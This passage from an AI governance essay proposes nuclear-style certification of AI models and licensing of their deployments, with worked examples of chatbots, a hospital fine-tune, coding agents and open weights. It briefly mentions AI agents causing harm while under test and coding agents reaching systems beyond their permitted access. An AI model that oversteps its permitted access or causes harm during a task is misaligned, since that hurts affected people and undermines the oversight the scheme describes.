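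Updates also add work. If the developer released a new version that needed 200 staff-days of extra model tests, and a tenth of the deployments needed another 5-day check, the update would take 700 staff-days. Three updates a year would take 2,100, which is more than the original review but still manageable. If the authority had to start again with each update, the three would take 21,000.

### The four uses under the scheme

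| Use | Route | Evidence it can reuse | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Notice | Tests of the public version, including its filters | A plan for monitoring and incidents |
| Hospital fine-tune | Licence from the health regulator | Findings about the original model's dangerous abilities | Behaviour tests on the altered weights, and trials with doctors |
| Coding agent | Notice in a closed workspace, licence for live systems | Hacking tests, for the tools and running times tested | What the agent can change, and who can stop it |
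| Open weights | A separate certificate for release | Results obtained with the safeguards off | Tests after cheap fine-tuning by skilled attackers |

The developer runs the chatbot, so it both holds the certificate and sends the notice. The authority should therefore test the chatbot for the people who will actually use it, including children and people in distress, before listing general conversation as a permitted use. The developer would need a licence if it later offered the chatbot as a therapist, even with the same weights and filters.

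The certificate's behaviour results would not apply to the hospital's altered weights. The hospital would still avoid the expensive tests for hacking and biological weapons, provided that training on its records had not taught the model anything dangerous. If the certificate required the developer to keep old versions available for, say, a year after releasing a new one, the hospital could stay on the old version until it had tested the replacement.

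An engineer could easily take the coding agent outside the terms of its certificate by accident, for example by giving it a password for the payment system. The certificate could require software that blocks such access until the company enters a licence number. The company might also prefer a single operator licence for all its agents, based on a review of how it grants permissions rather than of every new connection.

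Certifiers would have to assume that an open-weight model will run without filters, logs or refusals, so some models could be certified as hosted services but not for download. A hospital that downloaded a model would still need a licence, because the requirement applies to using a model to treat patients, wherever the weights came from. If a serious fault appeared later, the authority could at least warn known users and stop licensed uses.

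### Objections to two layers

Requiring both a certificate and a licence could leave nobody responsible for an accident. The developer might say that a hospital using the model had ignored a condition, and the hospital might reply that the model was certified. Nuclear law makes this harder, because the licensee must itself perform the required checks and make sure the plant passes them, even when another company designed the reactor. An AI authority could name who is responsible for each claim in the two safety cases. The developer would be responsible for the findings in the certificate, and the deployer for meeting the conditions and for anything the certificate did not cover.

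This scheme works less well when several systems interact. The hospital in Schnurr's example, which uses four AI systems, could hold a valid certificate for each and still set its alarms wrongly after one system is updated. Its licence should therefore cover the four systems together. When different companies' agents interact over the internet, no single organisation can test them together, so the scheme would not cover those interactions.

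A certificate could also make people less careful. A hospital manager may read "certified" as "safe" and cut the time doctors spend checking the model's output. A reviewer's mistake about the shared weights would affect every deployment that relied on the certificate, and the certificate would give that mistake official backing. The authority could reserve part of each licence review for tests that the developer did not write. The certificate could also state which problems testers had looked for and not found, instead of calling the model safe, though a busy manager might still read only the title.

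The objection about delay is partly right. If certification takes 60 days and a hospital licence takes 30, the hospital waits 90 days. Part 52 reduces the delay by letting a company get its site and design approved separately, and by moving most of the checking to before the plant is finished. The health regulator could similarly examine the hospital's staffing, training and emergency plans while the model was still under review. Only the tests that need the finished model would have to wait. Uses that need only a notice would face no second delay.

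The NRC also let a licensee make a construction change before the NRC had finished reviewing the amendment, if the licensee asked first and the NRC had no objection. The licensee had to undo the change if the NRC later refused the amendment. An AI authority could allow the same for changes that are easy to reverse, such as connecting a coding agent to a test copy of the payment system, but it should not do so for publishing weights. The comparison is limited because a reactor under construction has no fuel in it, while a model in a test can already do harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

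Like other compliance costs, certification would burden small developers most. If the authority charged $1,500 per staff-day, a 2,000-day review would cost $3 million. Companies that only use models would benefit. A small medical software firm, for example, could rely on the $3 million review and pay $7,500 for its own 5-day check. But it might feel obliged to buy from a large developer, because if it chose an uncertified model, it would have to produce the missing evidence itself.

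The authority could reduce this advantage by requiring certificates only for frontier models, and by running free basic tests on smaller models that licence applicants want to use. It should also avoid tying a certificate to one supplier. Under Part 52, the company that obtained a design certification is normally expected to supply the design, unless another company proves it is qualified. For open-weight models, any competent hosting company should be able to run the certified file, which would give deployers a choice of supplier.

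Models released abroad are the hardest case. A foreign developer could publish weights without seeking certification, and people could download them the same day. A domestic hospital or bank would still need a deployment licence, whatever model it used. The licensing authority could ask for a certificate, accept a foreign review along with a statement of differences, or pay for the missing tests. That would protect patients and customers, but not from people who never apply for a licence.

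Belfield proposes putting pressure on governments through the supply of chips. An international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without approved rules could not import the most advanced chips, which would make it harder for developers there to train a dangerous model. Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades. The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing huge, visible data centres. Belfield accepts that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.
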